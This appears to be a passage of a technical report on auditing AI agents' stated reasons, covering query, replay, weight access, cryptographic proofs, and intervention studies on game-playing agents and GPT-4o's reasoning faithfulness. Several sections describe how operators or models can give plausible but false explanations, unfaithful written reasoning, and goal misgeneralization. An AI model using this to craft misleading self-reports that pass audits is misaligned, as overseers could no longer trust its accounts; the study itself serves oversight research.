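An operator that publishes reasons for an agent's actions also decides what else to give an auditor. The auditor may receive only the published reasons. The operator may also let the auditor send test inputs to the policy, supply the records needed to rerun past decisions, or release the policy's weights (the numbers in the network that are set by training). Each level of access lets an auditor refute different kinds of reasons.

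| What the auditor holds | Reason in the behaviour | Reason in the computation | Reason in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences alone | Refutable only if statements conflict | Not refutable | Refutable only with outside knowledge |
| The right to query the policy | Refutable | Not refutable | Refutable only with outside knowledge |
| Records and replay | Refutable for the recorded step | Not refutable | Sometimes refutable from the order of events in the log |
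| The weights | Refutable | Refutable if the claim names an internal step | No easier than before |

Access to the policy adds little in the last column, because even a perfect copy of the cooling policy contains no information on whether servers heat the room. Most of the proofs behind the other columns are about classifiers that make one decision at a time, such as whether to grant a loan, so they need some adapting for agents that act in sequence.

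### The sentences alone

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) describe a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but tells them it was their shoes. They compare him to a company that explains its decisions to customers. In their model, a customer sends in her data and gets back a decision and an explanation. She can check that the explanation is true of her and that it fits the decision. The explanation must also be complete, meaning that anybody it applies to would get the same decision.

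Even under these strict terms, nobody can refute an explanation of a single decision on its own. The company can decide using a forbidden feature, then explain a different classifier that ignores the feature but gives this customer the same decision. Such a classifier always exists. When there are two possible decisions, exactly half of all classifiers that ignore the feature give the customer the same decision, because each can be paired with the classifier that reverses all its outputs, and only one of the two agrees with the company's decision.

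Several explanations together can reveal the company's use of a forbidden feature if two customers are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair exists exactly when the classifier uses a forbidden feature. To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and gave test customers the sensitive features of other customers. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they swapped all four sensitive features, and in 0.27% when they swapped only the one for sex and marital status. They report that finding such a pair with 99% confidence requires checking 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. Those figures seem to be for 99.9% confidence, since at these rates 107 and 1,704 pairs would be enough for 99%.

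A triggered-action statement usually claims less than a complete explanation does. "Fan on, triggered by high load" may mean that the fan runs whenever load is high, or only that high load made the difference this time. In five steps of the cooling log, load was high and the fan was off. Those steps refute the first reading but not the second, so they can't refute the statement if the operator never says which reading is meant.

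Customers could also pool the decisions and explanations they receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of inputs but can't choose the inputs. Each explanation gives a region around the input and a simple rule meant to match the classifier within that region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a rule that disagrees with the classifier on more than a tolerated share of the region.

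The amount of data this takes depends mainly on λ, the smallest probability that a random input falls inside an explanation's region. If the auditor wants an estimate accurate to within ε, there are constants c₀ and c₁ such that a sample no larger than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

can fail. For any auditing method, some classifier and some set of explanations will make it give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. For small ε, the sample therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a sample of about that order. They assume yes-or-no decisions, independently drawn inputs and at least one input that varies continuously.

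The proof of the lower bound uses the fact that an auditor can test a rule only on inputs inside its region. It constructs two groups of classifiers, one with about half of its explanations bad and the other with slightly more than half. Unless roughly 1/ε sampled inputs land in the same region, the decisions give the auditor no information about which group the classifier came from, and no single estimate of the share of bad explanations is close enough for both groups.

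The region an explanation applies to can be tiny. In one example, the inputs lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier gives the middle sphere the opposite decision from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region that a random input lands in with probability at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of inputs. For 13 inputs, the number used by the phone agent that chooses base stations, that limit is one in 531,441. An auditor testing ten random inputs a second would then wait about 15 hours on average for one to land in the region. Real controllers don't have this geometry, but the example shows how quickly regions can shrink as the number of inputs grows.

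Statements in words can be easier to check because they apply to more steps. If "very low" means the lowest fifth of readings, then a fifth of all steps can be used to check the claim "the agent raises the allocation when the data rate is very low". Such a broad claim is also more likely to be wrong. The theorem does not apply to Shapley values, because they include neither a region nor a rule.

### The right to query the policy

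An auditor who can choose a model's inputs doesn't have to wait for the relevant one to occur. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) define which questions such an auditor can answer. They call a property testable if it has the same value for any two models that give the same output for every input. Whether a model is sensitive to a given input is testable, so queries can refute a stated reason that is a claim about the model's behaviour.

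An auditor cannot test whether a reason is part of a policy's computation by querying the policy. Suppose the auditor has to decide whether a cooling policy used the load reading, and the policy is either the simple one, which never reads it, or the two-branch one, which does. The two policies give identical answers to every query, so choosing later queries based on earlier answers doesn't help. The auditor must reach the same verdict on both policies and will be wrong about one. This applies to any two policies with identical outputs, as long as the auditor sees nothing else, such as how long each answer takes.

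Random testing is enough to check for sensitivity. The auditor queries pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest and looks for a pair with different outputs. If a fraction ε of all such pairs have different outputs, the auditor will find one with probability 1 − δ after testing about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) random pairs.

Honest explanations can make an audit much faster. For a linear classifier, a counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input with a different decision. The difference between the two inputs is parallel to the classifier's weights, so one query shows whether a feature has any weight. In experiments with decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path through the tree as the explanation. For one income-prediction tree with 188 nodes, their auditor needed 11 queries on average, versus 248 for random testing.

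If the operator might lie, explanations no longer give the auditor an advantage. An anchor is an explanation that gives a region where the decision stays the same, and detecting an error of size Δ in one takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries. Testing the model's sensitivity directly takes about 1/Δ queries when a share Δ of pairs of inputs would reveal it, so Yadav and colleagues recommend ignoring the explanations when the operator might lie. If the operator answers every query from a model other than the one being audited, they see no way for the auditor to detect it and suggest that a trusted third party hold the model.

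Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, go further and argue that explanations become redundant once an examiner can query the system. Their examiner is looking for discrimination and can test for it directly. The argument is less convincing when the explanation itself needs checking, for example because engineers rely on it to predict what the agent will do.

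Published coefficients may be no help to someone trying to work out the agent's behaviour without querying it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two popular kinds, SHAP values and Integrated Gradients. Both are complete, meaning that the coefficients add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison inputs. Both are also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each coefficient depends only on its own input's function.

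The user's task is to tell two kinds of model apart, for example those whose output rises with a small increase in an input and those whose output falls. Any rule for doing this from complete and linear coefficients alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case probabilities of being right about each kind. Tossing a coin does as well. The theorem assumes that the range of possible models is wide enough to include certain simple piecewise linear functions, as it is for neural networks, and that some comparison inputs lie outside the neighbourhood in question.

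The proof starts with any behaviour near the recorded input and any target coefficient. It then changes the function farther from that input, where some of the comparison inputs lie, until the coefficient matches the target. Suppose a policy depends only on the data rate, and raises the allocation with probability 0.9 at the recorded rate and 0.1 on average over the log. Its coefficient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whatever it does at rates just above or below the recorded one. If the rate fell slightly, one policy with this coefficient could become more likely to raise the allocation, and another less likely.

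With one input, the 0.8 does correctly predict the average result of a larger change, in which an auditor replaces the reading with others from the log. Even this prediction can fail when there are two inputs. Suppose the cooling policy starts the fan when either reading is high, and the readings are independent and each high half the time. When both are high, each has a Shapley value of 0.125, yet changing either one alone never stops the fan.

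Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks.

Repeated queries work if the output can't change arbitrarily fast. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives a 92% probability that five random queries detect the sensitivity. For ten inputs at once, they estimate that reaching just over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is feasible for an overnight audit, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

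### Replaying a recorded decision

An auditor can query a policy to see what it does with made-up inputs. Records let the auditor start from a decision the agent actually took, but if the agent acts in sequence, they must include more than the last observation.

Many policies carry memory from step to step. For example, a cooling policy might start the fan when the average of the last ten temperature readings is above 25°C. Suppose all ten readings were 27°C, and the agent reports "fan on, triggered by high temperature". Lowering only the latest reading to 20°C gives an average of 26.3°C, and the fan still starts. Lowering the last three to 20°C gives 24.9°C, and the fan does not start. The agent's statement is true of the recent temperature but not of the latest reading, so the agent has to specify which one it is reporting.

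Memory also makes exhaustive testing impractical. Two readings that are each high or low give four possible observations at each step, but more than a million possible histories over ten steps. A language-model agent's memory is mostly the text so far, which a log can store in full.

When a policy is random, what the agent would have done can depend on how its program turns random numbers into actions. Suppose a policy starts the fan with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.5 after the auditor changes a reading. The program draws a number between 0 and 1, and the recorded seed reproduces the draw, 0.3. If the program starts the fan when the draw is below the probability, the fan runs in both cases. Another programmer might start the fan when the draw is above one minus the probability. The fan then runs before the change (0.3 is above 0.1) but not after it (0.3 is below 0.5), even though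 the probabilities and the seed are the same. The seed is still needed to confirm that a replay reproduces the recorded action, but a claim about what the agent would have done is better stated in probabilities. If the auditor can see only actions, 185 reruns with fresh seeds are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, which Yadav and colleagues also use for anchors.

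Some states can't be recreated. If the changed input leads to a different action, the later observations in the log no longer apply, because they followed from the action the agent took. An auditor can then continue only in a simulator, so the result depends on how good the simulator is. The changed input may also form a combination that never occurs, such as a normal data rate with a queue of waiting data as long as during congestion.

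### An audit of one statement

Suppose an agent reports "raised the allocation, triggered by a very low data rate, influence 0.8". The operator defines influence as how much the probability of raising the allocation falls when the data-rate reading changes to its median in the log and everything else stays the same. The audit below uses invented numbers.

1. Before anyone opens the records, the auditor and the operator agree on the definition, on the boundary for "very low" and on a margin of 0.1 for the influence.
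2. The operator publishes a digest of the log, so that nobody can change the log unnoticed, and the auditor picks a step at random.
3. The auditor checks that the data rate was below the boundary and that the allocation went up.
4. The auditor reruns the policy on the unchanged record. The probability of raising the allocation is 0.93, and the recorded seed reproduces the recorded action. If it didn't, the statement would be undecidable until the operator supplied whatever was missing.
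5. The auditor sets the data-rate reading to the median, leaves the other inputs and the memory alone, and reruns the policy. The probability falls to 0.14.
6. The difference is 0.79, which is within the margin, so the replay supports the statement. If the probability had fallen only to 0.90, the difference of 0.03 would have contradicted it.

A log may contain millions of statements, but an auditor needs surprisingly few replays to find out whether many of them are false. Suppose 5% are false and every replay is decisive, meaning that it always exposes a false statement. One random replay misses with probability 0.95, and n replays all miss with probability 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 0.0485, so 59 random replays find at least one false statement with 95% probability. (This sum and the table below are the author's own.)

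| Share of statements that are false | Replays needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of replays needed doesn't depend on the length of the log, as long as the log is much longer than the sample. It does assume that each replay settles whether a statement is true. If a replay exposes a false statement only half the time, finding one when 5% of the statements are false takes 119 replays instead of 59. If 59 decisive replays expose no false statement, some statements in the log may still be false, but a share of 5% or more would probably have been detected.

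The auditor also has to choose which steps to check, because an operator could avoid steps where the agent's statements are false. Even a random sample will probably miss false statements that occur only in rare emergencies. If emergencies matter most, the auditor should sample them separately.

Fifty-nine replays are far fewer than the enormous samples that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg require, because replay lets the auditor create the one input that tests the statement instead of waiting for informative inputs to arrive by chance. The auditor also tests only a single prediction about a single step, rather than a rule for a whole region.

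### What the weights add

An auditor who holds the weights can run a private copy of the policy, so the operator can't answer test inputs from a different model. The auditor can also inspect the policy's computation. In the two-branch cooling policy, the auditor can refute the claim that the policy ignores load by changing the load reading and watching which branch runs. A trained network has no labelled branches, so the auditor can refute a claim about its computation only if the claim specifies which internal units are involved and what they should do.

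Bordt and colleagues doubt that even full disclosure, including the source code and training data, would let an examiner decide whether an explanation is correct. They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, because different methods measure different things and the model gives no basis for choosing among them. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP values could differ even when their predictions matched. They also found it hard to tell the SHAP values of an accurate cancer classifier from those of one trained on random labels.

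This is a strong argument against asking how much each input "really" contributed, but a weaker one against a claim that specifies its own test. For example, there is one correct answer, for a given policy and record, to whether the fan stays off when the temperature reading is low and everything else is unchanged, even though someone chose to ask that question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which here means that equally good models can differ in which inputs they rely on more. For example, one network may rely more on temperature while an equally accurate one relies more on load. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that always puts the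 same input first is unfaithful to one of them, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete. The proof assistant Lean has verified the four-line proof.

If developers retrain an agent every month, the leading reason for the same action in the same situation can therefore change without anyone having lied.

### Proofs about a policy that stays secret

Operators often refuse to release weights for commercial reasons. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to give outsiders some of the same assurance without access to the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The operator then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation, which shows the recipient that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them.

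*ExpProof* gives a way to prove that the operator ran LIME correctly on the committed model. A dishonest operator could pick nearby inputs for which LIME gives a harmless-looking result, so the operator and the recipient each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the inputs. The proof covers the model's output for each of these inputs and the fit of the simple surrogate. Repeating the whole fit inside the proof would be slow, so the proof shows that the reported fit is close to the best possible one.

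For networks with two layers of 16 units and 300 nearby inputs, producing a proof took up to about 90 seconds on a large server, and checking one took about 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for the nearest change of decision took nearly five minutes per proof. A controller that acts ten times a second would make about 900 decisions during one 90-second proof, so an operator would have to prove explanations afterwards, for a sample of steps that an auditor chooses.

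Such a proof establishes that the number came from the stated procedure and the committed model, but not that the procedure tests for causes. An operator could prove that the 0.8 for server load follows from the cooling log, even though the policy never reads the load. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator can train a model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations. Once committed, that model would pass every check, and they say that preventing this would require a further proof about how the model was trained.

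The same cryptography would be more useful to an auditor if the operator proved what the committed policy outputs for the recorded observation, and what it outputs when only the load reading is changed, rather than proving a LIME fit. This would certify the result of an intervention on the agent's input, and it should take much less computation because it runs the policy twice, while LIME runs it 300 times. The auditor would still need to know that the recorded observation is genuine and that the committed policy is the one connected to the fan.

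## Tests that change what a control policy sees or computes

To find out whether a stated reason is true of a policy, someone has to change something, such as what the policy sees or computes, and watch how the policy responds. Researchers have run two kinds of these experiments on trained agents, most of which play games.

The first design alters the trigger named in the explanation. The researcher edits the input that the policy receives, or changes the environment itself, and checks whether the action changes. For the cooling agent, this means overwriting the load reading or moving jobs off the servers. The second design leaves the input alone and alters an activation, one of the numbers that the network computes on the way to its action. Claims about the agent's behaviour need only the first design. Claims about its computation need the second, because two policies can answer every query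 identically and still work differently inside. (With language-model agents, researchers can also edit the reason that the agent has written.)

### Heat maps of Atari games

Many explanations of game-playing agents start from a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen that shows where changes to the picture most affect the network's output. Some methods calculate the effect of each pixel, while others blur one patch at a time or mask whole objects. A researcher then looks at the bright regions, watches the agent play, and proposes an explanation that fits both. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, one well-known explanation is that the agent learns to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it.

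Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, seem to have been the first to test such stories systematically by intervention. They started by collecting 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. All 46 relied on bright regions as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with a further experiment, one of which just produced more saliency maps. Some claims, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, were too vague for any experiment to refute.

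To make the stories testable, Atrey and colleagues put them into a fixed form: certain things on the screen are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In the Breakout story, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to hit the ball there. They tested the stories with versions of the games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Because the game draws the altered screen itself, the screen has none of the blurs and grey patches that saliency programs use and that never occur in play.

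They tested three stories:

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** They shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent recognizes tunnels, the tunnel should stay about equally bright wherever it is. It became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not bring the original pattern back.
- **The score in Amidar.** In this game, which resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. They reset the score repeatedly, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All of these changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same.
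- **Enemies in Amidar.** The story was that the agent notices enemies that come close. Moving an enemy nearer or farther away had almost no effect on its saliency. In recorded play, one of the five enemies did show a weak but statistically significant correlation in the expected direction (−0.275). When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. Their results are mainly about the maps, though. In Breakout, they measured how brightly the map highlighted the moved tunnel, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels. In Amidar, the map correctly highlighted the score display, which mattered to the agent's behaviour even though the score has no role in the game, but it didn't show how the agent used the number. An explanation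 such as "Turned left, triggered by the displayed score, influence 0.8" would have the same gap, since different changes to the score harmed the agent to different degrees.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. If such an agent reported "moved right, triggered by the coin ahead", the training record could not be used to disprove the report, because the coin was ahead in every level and the agent moved towards it.

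When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, so the new levels had not simply confused it. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

Counting coins would have been a poor test of whether the agent was pursuing the coin, because the coin is often on the way. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an agent that couldn't see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often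 than that baseline, so the coin's influence may not have been exactly zero.

"Moves right" and "moves to the end wall" also fit all the training behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

The training method uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. Its estimate peaked just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An explanation computed from the critic would therefore have attributed the agent's movement to the wall, while the policy was just heading right. This illustrates the warning by Beechey and colleagues that Shapley values computed on a value function need not describe how the agent behaves.

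The CoinRun agent learned to move right whether or not there is a coin. This behavior is simple enough to state in one line, but it doesn't fit a triggered-action statement well because it has no trigger.

Varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. A maze game where a mouse looks for cheese needed more variation. The agent kept heading for the top right corner, where the cheese had been, until the cheese was spread over a fairly large area during training.

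In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The explanation "turned left because of the yellow line" would have described the agent well throughout training without showing whether the colour or the shape mattered. An intervention can answer such a question only if someone thinks to vary the two features separately.

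### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and the reason for a push may lie many moves ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside an agent that had no built-in model of the game in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent's network has three layers that each run three times per move, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board.

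The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For a given square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Probes given only the network's 32 activations for that square did far better than probes given the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer.

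The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along one or the other. Normally it chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

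| Route changed | Layer | Success with trained probes (%) | Success with random patterns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| The agent's | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
| The agent's | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| A box's | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| A box's | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the intervention seems to have worked by changing the plan. The evidence is strongest for box routes in the third layer, where random patterns rarely worked. In the other five rows of the table, random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between patterns (standard deviation up to 37.9 percentage points). Some of the effect in those cases may come simply from disturbing the network.

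### From probes to single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with another agent of the same design by examining each of its 96 channels. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. They labelled 59 of the 96 as path channels, in which a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

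They then erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the values from the current screen. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

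Taufeeque and colleagues could also trace in the weights how the agent builds a plan:

1. Some weights mark the first squares of possible paths next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Others extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

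This account led to a testable prediction. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where paths are short. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. When they removed the weights through which two directions compete, both plans stayed active, as expected.

In a further test, the researchers altered different groups of channels in 10,000 recorded moves and measured how often this made the agent take a different action that they had chosen.

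| What they altered | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that combine the next action across the board | 99.7 |
| Channels that hold the next action at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3 |
| Channels for the path of the agent | 53.2 |
| Probe for the paths of boxes | 82.5 |
| Probe for the path of the agent | 20.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the representation the probes found was "predictive, not causal", because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This is convincing for the agent's own path. But for boxes, the probe did almost as well as the channels, and Bush and colleagues' probes redirected their agent in most levels, so "less precisely causal" would be a fairer description.

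The table also shows a problem with reducing such a mechanism to one coefficient. The highest scores belong to channels that hold the action the agent is about to take. "Moved right, triggered by the next-action channel, influence 0.997" would be very well supported, but it means little more than that the agent moved right because it had already selected that move. The plan that led to the move is a more useful reason. A sentence can describe the plan ("pushed the box right to get it round the wall to the lower target"), but no single number can describe the search across many squares through which the agent chose that plan over others.

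### One cause and one coefficient

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the opposite end. They fix the form of the explanation in advance, as a causal model with one cause, one effect and one coefficient, and search for the cause that fits best. The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained agent, and add a small random shift to each action before the agent carries it out.
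2. Record the states, the actions and the total reward, Y.
3. Learn one function that condenses all the states and actions of an episode into a single number, Z, and another that condenses all the shifts into a single change in Z.
4. Fit the model Y = αZ + a constant + noise, so that changing Z in the small model affects Y in the same way as the real shifts affect the reward.

In one experiment, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright. The method showed that the agent did better swinging clockwise from the right than anticlockwise from the left, although the task is symmetrical. Directly comparing rewards from the two starting sides confirmed this. For a second pendulum agent, the method indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would help, and recordings showed that this agent often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction.

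The harder experiment used a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The method linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early, to balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table, and to balls that bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with the last two links.

The coefficient for table tennis, 0.0013, means nothing by itself because Z can be multiplied by any constant. If Z were measured in units a thousand times larger, the coefficient would be 1.3. Kekić and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, only one Z fits exactly, apart from this choice of scale. The explanation's content is all in Z, which has 32 weights for each variable at each of 150 time steps, or 4,800 per variable. The researchers interpret heat maps of these weights by eye, as people do with saliency maps, but they checked several of the interpretations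 against other data.

"Missed the ball because the arm swung forward too early" is still a reasonable short explanation. It is a reason in the world because it describes what the arm's movements cause. It doesn't explain why the policy swung the arm early, since the experiment shifted the agent's actions and not its observations or activations.

### Accurate concepts with little effect

A concept bottleneck makes a policy act through named concepts. An earlier example showed that the concept "servers busy" could be accurate while also carrying hidden information about the temperature. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much named concepts affect the output of trained networks. In their main test, one aircraft follows another through its manoeuvres. The four concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, and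 exactly two apply at any time.

One test swapped in internal representations of the concepts from similar flight situations, one group at a time, and measured how far the pitch and roll commands moved. In an existing design called CW-Net, the concepts were right 91.2% of the time for pursuit and 98.2% for climbing or diving. Yet the two concepts that applied accounted for only 50.0% of the effect on the commands, the same share as if the effect were spread evenly over all four. An explanation that listed the active concepts would have described the flight accurately but left out half of what moved the controls.

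Rountree and colleagues trained their own network with terms that penalized absent concepts for affecting the output and encouraged the concepts' separate effects to add up to the whole. Active concepts accounted for 94.5% of the effect, compared with 88.1% without these terms. A linear formula with one coefficient per concept would describe this network fairly well, because training pushed it towards that form.

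The network is a wrapper that takes the internal state of an existing policy and learns to imitate expert actions. If the original policy still flies the aircraft, the explanation describes the wrapper rather than the original policy. In a driving game, the new wrapper also matched the expert's actions less closely than CW-Net did, with an error of 0.0419 against 0.0015, although both could complete the task.

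### Unfamiliar states and backup routes

An intervention can put a policy in a state unlike any it encountered in training, as can the unrealistic input combinations used to compute some Shapley values. The CoinRun experiment was informative because the agent kept playing well after the coin was moved. If it had stood still, the result would not have shown whether it was looking for the coin or had just failed in an unfamiliar level.

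Researchers reduce this risk in several ways. Atrey and colleagues used the game itself to draw the altered screen. Taufeeque and colleagues let the network recompute the values they had erased, which keeps the activations closer to normal. Kekić and colleagues chose shifts just small enough not to degrade the agent's performance much. A test can also easily change more than intended, which statisticians call a fat-hand intervention. For example, moving the player in Amidar to test its response to one enemy also changes its distance from all the others.

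Backup mechanisms cause the opposite error, making a real cause look irrelevant. If a cooling agent starts the fan when either of two readings is high, and both are high, changing one to low does not stop the fan. Silencing one of two internal units that both store the temperature can also change nothing. Testing units together can reveal such causes, but there are many combinations to test. The Sokoban agent's 96 channels form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three.

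The Sokoban agent still solved some levels after the researchers erased what all 59 path channels had carried over. It may have rebuilt its plan from the current screen or used other channels. The experiment was not designed to distinguish these possibilities.

### How long the tests take

Changing one named reading in a recorded observation takes a single extra run of the policy, so a fast controller could do it within a control step. Finding out what to test takes much longer. Kekić and colleagues simulated 10 million episodes for each agent, which took about 150 processor-core hours for each pendulum agent and 3,400 for table tennis. Training the small model took another two to five hours on a graphics processor. In Sokoban, people had to inspect the channels and build the test levels by hand.

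Most of this work can happen before the agent is deployed. Once somebody has labelled the path channels, a program can read the Sokoban agent's plan from numbers that the network already computes. Rountree and colleagues' wrapper likewise does the most computationally demanding part during training, then produces its concepts and its action in the same pass. Retraining the agent can make the labels obsolete, but relabelling need not start from scratch, because Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channel in four more networks with a simple automatic method. It labels each channel by how well the channel predicts later moves.

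## Tests of agents that state their own reasons

Researchers can change a language-model agent's written reason, as well as its inputs and activations. What they can learn from changing the reason depends on when the agent wrote it.

Suppose a language model controls the fan in the server room. In one design, it writes "load is high, so the room is heating up" and then "fan on". The model produces the action from text that includes the reason, so the reason can influence the action, though it may not. The driving model *Alpamayo-R1* also writes its reason first. In another design, the model outputs "fan on" and someone then asks it why. This explanation comes too late to affect the action and can only report, accurately or not, why the model acted.

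When an agent writes its reason before acting, researchers can test the reason by editing it and checking whether the action changes. To test a reason written after the action, they have to compare it with something they already know about the decision, so they plant a cue in the input or train the model to follow a known decision rule.

### Editing the written reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. Each test has four steps:

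1. The agent writes a series of reasoning steps and an answer.
2. A program rewrites the first step so that it contradicts the original.
3. The agent continues from the altered step, writing new later steps and a new answer.
4. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rates how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1.

The faithfulness score is one minus the similarity. If the answers are nearly the same despite a strong contradiction, the test counts as a violation.

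| Questions | Mean faithfulness score | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92 |
| Science | 0.030 | 96 |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20 |

In one test, the agent had to start from the claim that humans are not changing the climate, yet it gave almost the same answer as before (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answers come from what the model learned in training.

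That is plausible for well-known facts, but step 3 weakens the evidence. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original answer. A fan controller that writes "load is low; no, the reading shows high load" and then starts the fan could be relying entirely on its written reasoning, including the correction. A stricter test would keep the altered reasoning fixed and require an immediate answer. Another problem is that an agent that accepts any false premise inserted into its reasoning would get the highest score.

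The size of the experiment is unclear too. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but its discussion refers to 30 audits with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The percentages in the table can't all come from 30 audits, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 audits and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12, which makes at least 35 in total.

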